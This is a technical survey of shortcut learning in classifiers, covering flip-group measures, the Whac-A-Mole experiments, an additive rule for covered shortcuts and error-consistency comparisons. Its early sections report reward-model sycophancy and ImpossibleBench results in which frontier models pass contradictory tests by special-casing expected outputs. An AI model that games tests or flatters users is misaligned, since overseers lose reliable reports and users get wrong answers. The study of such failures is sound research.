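A reward model that favours agreement trains the language model to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this by adding "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the question. The reward model then scores an answer that agrees with the suggestion and one that doesn't. The table shows how often, in percent, a wrong suggestion made the reward model favour the wrong answer when it had previously favoured the right one. The second number in each cell is the rate after a repair removes the direction in the model's internal features that separates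 agreement from disagreement.

| Reward model | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 → 78.5 | 55.3 → 56.9 | 58.4 → 57.6 | 68.7 → 64.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 → 42.2 | 34.6 → 35.9 | 33.6 → 31.0 | 54.5 → 30.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 → 22.3 | 21.9 → 19.4 | 19.5 → 15.3 | 36.5 → 16.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 → 88.7 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 55.4 → 52.4 |
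| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 → 46.9 | 23.9 → 22.3 | 11.7 → 11.0 | 30.5 → 17.7 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B followed 12% of the wrong suggestions on one dataset and 51% on another, so a single figure for a model's sycophancy would mean little. The repair usually helped, but it made AllenAI-Llama-8B clearly worse on mathematics. These are open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the reward models behind frontier systems may behave differently.

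Some of these changes may have nothing to do with agreement. A reward model that only slightly preferred the correct answer could switch after any extra sentence, so the test needs a control sentence of similar length that suggests no answer. Agreement is also appropriate when the user is right, so *One Bias After Another* reports a second rate, which measures how often a correct suggestion fixes a reward model's wrong preference. A repair that lowered both rates equally would have made the model ignore correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

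Researchers can also plant the shortcut themselves, as they do in composed image datasets. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, trains reward models on that dataset and tests them on answers that are flattering but wrong. The standard reward model did poorly even on natural examples, especially when much of the training data contained the phrase.

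### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

A model that deliberately games the program checking its work can produce failures that look like shortcut learning. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification. No honest solution can pass, so every pass means that the model exploited the tests, for example by writing code that returns the expected output for a particular input. The frontier models of 2025 did this often, and stronger models generally did it more. A learned shortcut fails when its cue no longer predicts the right answer, but a model that games a checker can pass a task it has never seen, because it responds to the checker itself. The pass rate alone doesn't show why a model followed the tests, since it may have taken them to be the real requirements. The prompt should therefore state that the specification takes priority,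 and someone should read what the model wrote before it passed.

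## Scoring methods when several shortcuts are present

A mitigation method can make a model less dependent on one shortcut but less accurate on images where another shortcut fails. Alavi found an example in a rebuilt version of UrbanCars, where the background and a second object both usually match the type of car. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%, but accuracy on images where only the second object didn't match the car fell from about 88% to about 76%.

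Worst-group accuracy doesn't capture this loss because the worst group is usually the one where both shortcuts disagree with the label. Average accuracy also fell, from 98.5% to 92.2%, but it doesn't show which images the model got wrong. The loss varied a lot across the three training runs, so 12 points is a rough estimate.

### Five measures

The basic measure is accuracy on every flip group $G_F$, where $F$ is the set of shortcuts that disagree with the label:

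$$\text{Acc}_F=\Pr\big[f(x)=y \mid x\in G_F\big].$$

Two shortcuts give four group scores, which fit in one row of a table. Eight give 256, so the tester has to average over related groups, such as those in which only untreated shortcuts disagree with the label.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, compare each flip group with ordinary accuracy, which weights the groups by their share of the training data:

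$$\text{Gap}_F=\text{Acc}_F-\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}} .$$

UrbanCars measures three gaps, each the change from ordinary accuracy on images where the background, the object or both disagree with the label. A gap can shrink because ordinary accuracy has fallen. SUBG, a method that discards training images until all groups are the same size, had a background gap of −4.7 points, compared with −15.3 for ERM. But SUBG's ordinary accuracy was only 71.1%, so it correctly classified 66.4% of the images where only the background disagrees, while ERM correctly classified 82.3%. The smallest groups in UrbanCars have about 10 training images each, so SUBG had only about 80 images to train on. Reports should therefore always give ordinary accuracy alongside the gaps.

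With an exact edit, which changes one shortcut and nothing else, the tester can also compare answers image by image. If $T_j(x)$ is the image $x$ after an edit to shortcut $j$, the share of changed answers is

$$\Gamma_j=\Pr\big[f(T_j(x))\neq f(x)\big].$$

Counting the answers that change when a shortcut is edited can reveal reliance that group averages hide. On Waterbirds, swapping the background changed 8.4% of the answers from Alavi's DFR model, even though its similar accuracy on all four groups (92.2% to 94.2%) suggested that it no longer used the background. The same test changed 13.1% of answers for ERM and 1.5% for a network trained on such swaps. Some of the DFR model's answers must have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the two largely canceled out. Each swap also brings in a new photograph, so part of the 8.4% may be due to other details of the scene.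 An edit that picks the shortcut's value at random leaves it unchanged half the time, so it will change about half as many answers as one that always reverses it.

The fourth measure is how far the edit moves the model's score. Let $m(x)$ be the score for the right class minus the score for the other class. The effect of the edit on one image is

$$D_j(x)=m(x)-m(T_j(x)),$$

and the measure is the average of $|D_j(x)|$. It detects reliance that is too weak to change an answer by itself. However, a network whose scores are all three times as large gives the same answers and has three times the effect. In Alavi's first trials with the cat and dog images, the scale of the scores differed about fivefold between training runs of the same network. It is therefore safer to compare shortcuts within one model, or to divide each effect by the effect of replacing the core feature.

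Finally, the tester can repeat the experiment at several correlation strengths in the training data, because this can change the conclusion, as a worked example below shows. Varying the strength in the test set adds no information once every flip group has its own score.

All five measures cover only shortcuts the tester knows about. Steinmann and colleagues warn that removing the known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit others, and the usual evaluation would not detect that.

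### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with a range of methods and found that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. The table gives ordinary accuracy in percent and the three gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Gap, background disagrees | Gap, object disagrees | Gap, both disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
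| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
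| SUBG, background labels | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When GroupDRO and SUBG were given labels for only one shortcut, they reduced the gap for that shortcut but at least doubled the gap for the other. Giving them labels for both shortcuts prevented this but lowered ordinary accuracy. Even CutMix, a general technique that pastes part of one training image into another, nearly tripled the background gap.

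The two JTT rows differ only in how long the first model trained, yet they have opposite weaknesses. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which an ordinary network learns the shortcuts. After one pass through the data (an epoch), its answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two, both figures were about 71%. So if the first model trains for one epoch, its mistakes are mainly on images with a mismatched background, and if it trains for two, they include more images with a mismatched object. JTT gives extra weight to those mistakes, so it mostly corrects the shortcut that the first model was using.

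Looking at one gap at a time can also make a repair seem more complete than it is. With background labels, GroupDRO has a background gap of only −4.2 and SUBG has none, so both appear to have dealt with the background. But GroupDRO's gap grows from −26.9 when only the object is mismatched to −56.5 when the background is mismatched too, while SUBG's gap does not grow. GroupDRO's model still used the background, but the background gap mostly missed this because it was measured with a matching object.

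All the methods, including those that train without shortcut labels, used labelled validation images to decide when to stop training. Results can also depend on how a method is implemented. When both shortcuts disagreed, DFR had a gap of −45.2 points in Li and colleagues' experiment and −3.6 in Alavi's. Alavi retrained the last layer on a balanced validation set with 125 images per group. Li and colleagues used the shortcut labels of the training set, where the rarest groups have about 10 images, which probably explains most of the difference.

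#### Three shortcuts in ImageNet

The second experiment used ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to each ImageNet validation photograph. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on the original photographs to 49.4% on the watermarked ones. Across a wide range of models, none newer than early 2023, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. But on photographs of cartons, the watermark raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 40 points, because the network associates the watermark with cartons.

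Li and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using edits aimed at one shortcut at a time. The texture gap is the accuracy lost when a program repaints the photographs in other styles. The background gap is the accuracy lost when the background comes from an image of a random class instead of the same class.

| Edits used in training | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Change on cartons | Texture gap | Background gap |
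|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.39 | −25.40 | +30 | −69.43 | −5.19 |
| Watermark | 76.32 | −5.78 | +14 | −69.31 | −5.34 |
| Texture | 75.94 | −25.93 | +36 | −63.99 | −5.66 |
| Background | 76.03 | −25.01 | +36 | −68.41 | −4.67 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.25 | −6.18 | +10 | −61.00 | −3.82 |

Each kind of edit reduced the gap for the shortcut it targeted. Li and colleagues also conclude that the edits amplified other shortcuts, but the evidence for that is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. The rise on cartons from 30 to 36 points is a difference of three photographs, because the validation set has only 50 for that class. With background edits, the other watermark measure moved slightly in the opposite direction, from −25.40 to −25.01. The background gap never widened by more than half a point.

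Some differences between pretrained models are larger. One model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 19.8 points on artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, whereas an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture lost 50.4. But its background gap was 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ordinarily trained model. These figures come from training only a new last layer on fixed features. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, the background gap was 4.4.

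#### The proposed remedy

Last Layer Ensemble (LLE) covers several known shortcuts at once. It needs to know what kind each shortcut is but needs no shortcut label for each training image, and it works as follows:

1. For every shortcut, a program makes edited copies of the training images, such as copies with a watermark or a new background.
2. All the images go through one shared feature extractor, and each kind of edit gets its own last layer. Another last layer trains on the unedited images.
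3. An additional classifier learns to recognize which kind of edit an image has had.
4. At test time, this classifier determines how much weight each last layer's answer gets.

Li and colleagues separated the layers because edits can interfere with each other. For instance, repainting a photograph in another style can make its watermark stand out more. Training a single last layer on all the edits produced wider texture and background gaps than LLE did. Keeping the separate layers but weighting them equally widened the watermark gap from −6.2 to −17.8.

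LLE had the best overall results on both datasets, but the tests resemble its training edits. The texture test uses the same repainting technique as those edits, and the gap shrank by about eight points there, compared with only about one on real artworks and other renditions. On UrbanCars, the training edits swap the same two things that the test varies. Alavi trained one ordinary network, without an ensemble, on exact edits of both, and its three gaps were −0.5, −2.1 and +0.5. Covering both shortcuts therefore seems to matter more on that dataset than how the last layers are arranged.

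### An additive rule for flip groups

Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* explains these results with a simple model in which features vote for a class with different weights. Alavi discloses that AI assistants helped draft the proofs, but the central rule follows from Bayes' theorem in a few lines.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each feature, including the core feature, points to one of them. Feature $f$ points to the right class with probability $p_f$, and the features are independent given the label. Write $x_f$ for the class that feature $f$ points to. The observation $x_f=+1$ has probability $p_f$ if the label is +1 and $1-p_f$ if it is −1, so it multiplies the odds of +1 by $p_f/(1-p_f)$. The observation $x_f=-1$ divides the odds by the same factor. Because the features are independent, the factors multiply and their logarithms add:

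$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\sum_f w_f\,x_f,\qquad w_f=\ln\frac{p_f}{1-p_f}.$$

Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, also models the log-odds as a weighted sum. With enough data, it learns exactly these weights.

To cover a shortcut, one trains on copies of the data in which its value is random. It then points to the right class half the time, so its weight becomes $\ln 1=0$, and the other weights stay the same. Let $U$ be the set of shortcuts that remain uncovered. For examples in flip group $G_F$ whose core feature points to the right class, the total vote for the right class is

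$$M(F)=w_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\in U,\ j\notin F}w_j-\sum_{j\in U,\ j\in F}w_j .$$

The classifier answers correctly when this margin is positive, that is, when the core feature and the shortcuts that agree with the label outweigh the shortcuts that disagree with it.

Take a core feature that is right 88% of the time, a background that is right 95% of the time and a watermark that is right 90% of the time. Their weights are ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. With the watermark flipped, the margin is 1.99 + 2.94 − 2.20 = +2.74 (the sums here use unrounded weights). Covering the background removes its 2.94, which leaves −0.20, and the classifier now gets the whole group wrong. The complete table is:

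| Shortcuts that disagree with the label | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.13 | +4.19 | +4.94 | +1.99 |
| Watermark | +2.74 | −0.20 | +4.94 | +1.99 |
| Background | +1.25 | +4.19 | −0.95 | +1.99 |
| Both | −3.15 | −0.20 | −0.95 | +1.99 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 97.8% | 90% | 95% | 88% |

With nothing covered, the classifier predicts the class that at least two of the three features indicate. With the background covered, only the watermark and the core remain, and the classifier follows the watermark when they disagree, which is why its ordinary accuracy is then 90%.

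In the worst case, with both shortcuts flipped, covering the background still improves the margin from −3.15 to −0.20. More generally, every uncovered shortcut in the group with the lowest margin points to the wrong class, so covering one always removes evidence for that class, and worst-group accuracy can't fall. But it may not rise either. In this example it is 0% both before and after covering the background, so reporting it alone would miss the increase in failing groups from one to two.

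Under the rule, covering shortcut $j$ breaks a group in which $j$ agrees with the label exactly when $0<M(F)\le w_j$, meaning the group was correct before but depended on that shortcut's vote. Every group is correct if the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so some shortcuts can sometimes be left uncovered. If the core feature in the example were right 92% of the time (a weight of 2.44), covering the background alone would fix every group.

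A widening gap is thus weak evidence that the model now relies more on the other shortcut. In the example, the watermark's weight stays at 2.20, and the group fails because the background, which happened to point to the right answer, no longer helps. Li and colleagues describe the effect as amplified reliance, but accuracy alone can't distinguish that from the loss of the background's help. Testers can help distinguish the two by comparing how much the model's score changes after a watermark edit with how much it changes after the core feature is replaced.

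Alavi proves the same rule for data without noise, in which the core and every uncovered shortcut always agree with the label. Training by gradient descent then approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, and each feature's weight in the vote is the square of its size in the input. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour larger features. Suppose the core has a squared size of 1 and three shortcuts have 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. If the two smaller shortcuts disagree with the core, the vote is 1.81 to 1.13 for the correct label. Covering the largest shortcut makes it 1 to 1.13, so the classifier gets that group wrong.

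### Tests of the rule

Alavi first fitted logistic regression to simulated data with randomly chosen correlation strengths. When Alavi edited all 100,000 training examples, the rule correctly predicted whether group accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. When Alavi edited only half of the examples, the covered shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted drops occurred.

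The next test trained used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-2S, the bird photographs with a background and a watermark as shortcuts. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on the group where only the watermark was flipped, from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering the watermark instead raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy on the group where only the background was flipped, from 91.9% to 86.2%. Both drops were several times larger than the variation over five runs. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

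The rule also predicts that a covered shortcut will make no further difference. After covering the background, the network scored 93.5% with only the watermark flipped and 93.4% with both flipped. After covering the watermark, it scored 86.2% with only the background flipped and 85.8% with both flipped. Li and colleagues' SUBG results have the same pattern, with gaps of −36.4 and −35.8.

The cat and dog images with four shortcuts allowed a more thorough test. Alavi trained networks with every possible set of covered shortcuts and looked at what happened in each flip group after covering one more, which gave 512 cases:

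| State of the newly covered shortcut in the group | Cases | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disagreed with the label | 256 | rise | +28.1 |
| It agreed, and an uncovered shortcut disagreed | 148 | fall | −32.7 |
| It agreed, and no uncovered shortcut disagreed | 108 | none | −8.5 |

About 73% of the cases changed by a statistically significant amount, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

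Within a single trained network, the effects of several flips added up almost exactly. For each image, Alavi measured the effect $D_j(x)$ of flipping each shortcut alone, subtracted the relevant effects from the original score, and used the result to predict the network's answer. On groups with two or more flips, the predicted accuracy was within one point of the actual accuracy on average. Testing eight shortcuts might therefore require only nine versions of each image instead of 256. The largest error was 16 points, so the most important groups still need a direct test.

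An experiment on text also shows a small sign of the effect. Alavi trained BERT on MNLI with a method that adds families of rewritten sentence pairs one after another. Accuracy on HANS fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after the first family, then reached 62.3% with six families. The drop is about twice the variation between runs, so it may be partly chance.

### Where the linear theory fails

The all-or-nothing theory predicts that a model gets every example wrong in a group with a negative margin, but the ResNet-50 still classified 93.5% of the birds correctly after losing the background's support. Some birds are easier to recognize than others, so each photograph has its own core weight. On the cat and dog images, a version of the rule that uses each image's measured scores predicted the size of the changes fairly well (a correlation of 0.85).

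The last row of the table above shows a clearer failure. Those groups should not have changed, but they lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came from covering the last remaining shortcut, which lowered the score by 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 in the other cases. The rule applies only to images whose core feature points to the right class, and a network often can't recognize the animal in such small pictures. The last shortcut had supplied the right answer for those images until it was covered.

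The weights also don't always stay the same. In the training run where the ordinary network barely used the stripes, randomizing them moved the score by only 0.08, but by 2.97 after Alavi had covered the other three shortcuts. Here the network really had started to rely on another shortcut, which the fixed-weight version of the theory can't explain. *MiMu* (2025), which introduces a mitigation method for transformers, hypothesizes that a model may rely less on strong shortcuts when they occur together with weak ones, but leaves the effect on ordinarily trained models to future work.

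The theory also assumes that the classifier has access to the core feature. Alavi kept an ordinary network's features for the cat and dog images and retrained only the last layer, with all four shortcuts covered. Worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%, compared with about 71% for retraining the whole network. The same weakness in the earlier layers had limited DFR. On Waterbirds-2S, where the network had already learned useful features from ImageNet, retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%.

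### Shortcuts that hide behind each other

Alavi then doubled the number of shortcuts in the cat and dog images to eight, each with a strength of 0.95, and covered only the first four. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.2%, and worst-group accuracy was 0.0% both times. But on the 15 groups in which only uncovered shortcuts were flipped, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. The other four each had a single flipped shortcut, which the three remaining uncovered shortcuts could still outweigh.

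The additive rule explains the drop. If three of the four uncovered shortcuts disagree with the label, the vote among all eight roughly equal shortcuts is five to three for the right answer, but removing the four covered shortcuts makes it three to one against. Robustness to the first four shortcuts did not transfer to the others.

Eight shortcuts are also hard to detect by counting changed answers. If they have equal votes, flipping one more can change the answer only when about half already disagree with the label, which is true of fewer than one image in 2,000. In the actual networks, randomizing any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the answers. A discovery procedure that compared this rate with the rate for harmless edits found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one shortcut in another, and all eight in the remaining run.

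The same procedure found all eight shortcuts in every run when it measured the change in the score instead. Flipping a shortcut of weight $w_j$ moves the score by $2w_j$ regardless of the other shortcuts. After training on edits of the shortcuts the procedure had found, the network reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as the 68.6% it reached when Alavi specified all eight in advance.

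A tester who can see a model's answers but not its scores can partly solve the problem by flipping several shortcuts together. The score test has a weakness too, because it also detects shortcuts that never change an answer. If the core outweighs all the shortcuts combined, each edit still changes the score, but the model gets every flip group right.

### Varying the correlation strength

Whether a method appears to cause harm can depend on the strength at which the tester happens to run the experiment. In the worked example, keep the core at 0.88 and the watermark at 0.90, and vary the strength of the background. The table gives the margin for the group in which only the background disagrees with the label:

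| Background strength in training | Nothing covered | Watermark covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +2.46 | +0.26 |
| 0.95 | +1.25 | −0.95 |
| 0.99 | −0.41 | −2.60 |

Covering the watermark does no harm to this group at 0.85, but at 0.95 it turns right answers into wrong ones. At 0.99, the group was already failing, so comparing accuracies would again show no harm. The effect is visible only between 0.88, where the background's weight equals the core's, and about 0.985, where it equals the combined weight of the core and watermark.

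Testing three or four training strengths on both sides of the expected threshold would show whether a result is specific to one setting, but every method would have to be retrained for each strength. Alavi varied the strengths only in the simulations, and Li and colleagues used a single strength for UrbanCars, so the width of this range is unknown for deep networks. The accuracy of deep networks changes gradually, so the limits of the range are probably less sharp than in the linear model.

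## Telling whether two mitigation methods fix the same failure

Two methods can reach the same worst-group accuracy and still leave a model with different weaknesses. *UNMASK* contains an unusually clear example. Its researchers trained RoBERTa on MNLI in several ways and grouped the test pairs by label and by the presence of a negation word. Three methods tied at 77.0% on the worst group, the neutral pairs with negation, where each got an average of 67 out of 87 right over three runs. But they differed on the HANS pairs where word-overlap rules give the wrong answer (accuracy in percent):

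| Training method | MNLI, worst group | HANS, shared words | HANS, consecutive words | HANS, complete phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| Product of experts (PoE) | 77.0 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 |
| PoE with group weights | 77.0 | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 |
| SCER | 77.0 | 81.8 | 27.8 | 46.0 |

PoE trains the main model together with a small model whose only input is which known patterns a text contains. The small model already accounts for those patterns, so the main model gains little by learning them. SCER penalizes directions in the network's internal features that are associated with a spurious attribute. The researchers gave PoE all the patterns that their edits had confirmed, including word overlap, but gave SCER only negation. SCER and both versions of PoE therefore helped with negation, but only the PoE versions clearly helped with overlap. The HANS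 scores varied by about three to seven points between runs, but both versions of PoE scored higher than SCER on all three rules.

### Comparing methods shortcut by shortcut

A tester can look for such differences in four steps:

1. Score each method on every flip group, and include an ordinarily trained model.
2. Check whether the two methods' errors fall on the same items.
3. Train a model with both methods at once.
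4. Test both methods on a shortcut that nobody used to train or tune them.

Both methods need the same starting network, training data and tuning effort, and each needs several runs. If only one receives group labels, a difference in the results may come from the labels.

Results on several datasets can stand in for the first step when no dataset has all the shortcuts. Alavi compared methods on standard benchmarks with the same pretrained ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

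| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |

GroupDRO and ShortcutProbe score within a point of each other on Waterbirds but 25 points apart on one-to-one Spawrious, where ShortcutProbe does no better than ordinary training. GroupDRO relies on group labels to identify the shortcut, whereas ShortcutProbe infers it from the model's mistakes on held-out images (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025). It looks for features shared by images of different classes that the model assigns to the same class.

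Let $v$ be the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before its last layer. ShortcutProbe learns a matrix $A$ and keeps only the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by the columns of $A$:

$$s=A(A^{T}A)^{-1}A^{T}v .$$

It chooses $A$ so that the last layer gives the same answer from $s$ as from $v$, even when that answer is wrong. It then retrains the last layer to minimize $\lambda L_{\text{ori}}/L_{\text{spu}}$, where $L_{\text{ori}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{spu}}$ is the loss when the layer sees only $s$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The retrained layer should classify the images correctly but do badly from $s$ alone.

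If the held-out images have the same backgrounds as the training images, a network trained on Spawrious makes few mistakes on them, so ShortcutProbe has few errors to learn from. That probably explains the 55.1%. The method can also mistake part of the core feature for a shortcut. For example, the model may misclassify a landbird shaped like a duck because it shares features with waterbirds.

Spawrious also differs from Waterbirds in its classes and images, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. A composed dataset with several shortcuts is better for finding this out, because the same birds or cars appear in every group.

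### Measuring the overlap of errors

Equal scores on every flip group still don't show that two models fail on the same images. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed in 2020 for comparing networks with people, measures this. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the two models, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be

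$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

and error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

If two models are each right on 800 of 1,000 items and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| The models' errors | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
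|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 1 |
| independent | 640 | 40 | 0.68 | 0 |
| never on the same item | 600 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

When the accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. For models with accuracies of 90% and 70%, the highest possible agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.66, so κ can be at most 0.41. Testers who compare κ across pairs of methods should also report each pair's maximum.

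Pooling the flip groups inflates κ. Suppose both models are right on every image whose background matches the bird and on 60% of the rest, with independent errors. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, each model scores 80%. They agree on all the matched images and 52% of the mismatched ones, or 76% in total, which gives a κ of 0.25. Within the mismatched group κ is 0, so the pooled value reflects only that both models score lower on the same group, which the table of group scores already shows.

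Some birds are also hard for any network because they are small or partly hidden, and these raise κ within a group. Two runs of the same method from different random starts give a useful baseline for κ. If two different methods agree about as well as those runs do, their errors are no evidence that they fix different failures.

Error consistency needs a large test group. At 80% accuracy and a true κ of 0, the 95% margin of error is about 0.40 with 50 images and about 0.04 with 5,794, the number of birds in each Waterbirds-2S flip group. It also doesn't account for which wrong answer a model gave, so with several classes the tester should count how often the wrong answers match.

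A more direct comparison is to check which of the ordinary model's errors each method corrects. Suppose the model gets 200 images wrong and each method corrects 120 of them. If the corrections were unrelated, both methods would correct about 72 of the same images (0.6 × 120). An overlap near 120 would suggest that the methods fix the same failure, and one near the minimum of 40 that they fix different ones. Retraining the ordinary model from a new random start also corrects some of its errors, so the overlap between those corrections and each method's is a necessary control. Any new errors the methods introduce need to be counted separately.

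### Combining the methods

The third step requires four models: one with neither method, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If the methods fix the same failure, using both should help little more than using the better one alone. In Alavi's Waterbirds-2S experiments, covering both shortcuts reduced worst-group error to 1.8%, compared with 6.6% for covering only the background, as one would expect if the methods fix separate failures.

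PoE with group weights adds weights based on the same patterns PoE already uses. For BERT, the weights raised accuracy on HANS only from 63.8% to 65.0%, with a standard deviation of over four points between runs. On CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model labels as toxic or not, they lowered RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 61.8%. These results are consistent with the two methods addressing the same failure.

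Combining two methods may also fail to help even when they fix different failures, because one method may undo the other or a third shortcut may still outweigh the core feature. Measuring how far each edit moves the model's score can reveal a repair that does not show up in accuracy. If the combination does help, the gain may come only from extra training, so each method alone should get as many training steps as the combination.

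### Unused and unlearned core features

A model that relies on a shortcut may have learned the core feature and given it too little weight, or it may never have learned it. Retraining only the last layer can fix the first problem but not the second. The clearest evidence is Alavi's comparison of last-layer and full retraining on edited images (worst-group accuracy in percent):

| Network and data | Before | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
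|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, Waterbirds-2S | 66.5 | 95.7 | 98.2 |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch, cats and dogs | 0.0 | 19.0 | 71.3 |

The last layer alone gave 92% of the possible improvement on the birds (29.2 of 31.7 points) and 27% on the cats and dogs.

Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, image size and number of shortcuts. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a tester would train the same architecture on the same images twice, once from scratch and once from pretrained weights, and then retrain the last layer of each model.

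Low accuracy after retraining the last layer doesn't prove that the core feature is missing either. The features may contain it in a form that a linear layer can't use, or the retraining may have gone wrong. *UNMASK* reports an example of faulty retraining with DFR's original recipe on BERT. Accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, whereas RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%. The quality of BERT's features didn't vary enough between runs to explain a 28-point spread, so most of it must come from how the last layer was fitted. *UNMASK* uses a more stable version of DFR for its main results.

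Any comparison of two mitigation methods should include whether each can change the network's earlier layers. DFR and ShortcutProbe find the shortcut in different ways, but both retrain only the last layer, so neither can add a core feature that the network lacks.

### Other causes of a low worst-group score

A group can also score badly because its class is rare, because its background is rare, or because that background never appeared in training. Here are four invented training sets of 1,000 bird photographs:

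| Problem | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| Class imbalance | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Rare attribute | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Unseen attribute (tested on city streets) | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The background is correlated with the bird only in the first set. Weighting the two classes equally would help with the second set but not with the first, where the classes are already balanced. Weighting all four groups equally could help with the first three sets, but not with the last, which has no images of city streets to weight.

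Class imbalance can reduce worst-group accuracy to 0% even without a shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, a class with share $\pi$ of the training data starts with log-odds of $\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, which is −1.32 if 21% of the birds are waterbirds. A core feature that is right 75% of the time adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 when it indicates a waterbird. The total for a waterbird is therefore −0.23 even when the core feature is correct, so the model labels every bird a landbird.

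Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, studied 22 methods on benchmarks from SubpopBench, a collection that covers several of these problems. To measure how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they trained an ordinary model and one that gives small groups more weight, and compared the probabilities that the two assign to the right answers in the worst group:

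$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{right answers}\mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{right answers}\mid \text{ordinary model})} .$$

A high $K$ means that reweighting helps a lot. These are the best methods on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | K | Best method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | DFR | 87.8% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | CBLoss | 75.1% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA | 87.0% |
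| CivilComments | 1.00 | GroupDRO | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | GroupDRO | 75.6% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | −0.47 | Focal | 37.8% |

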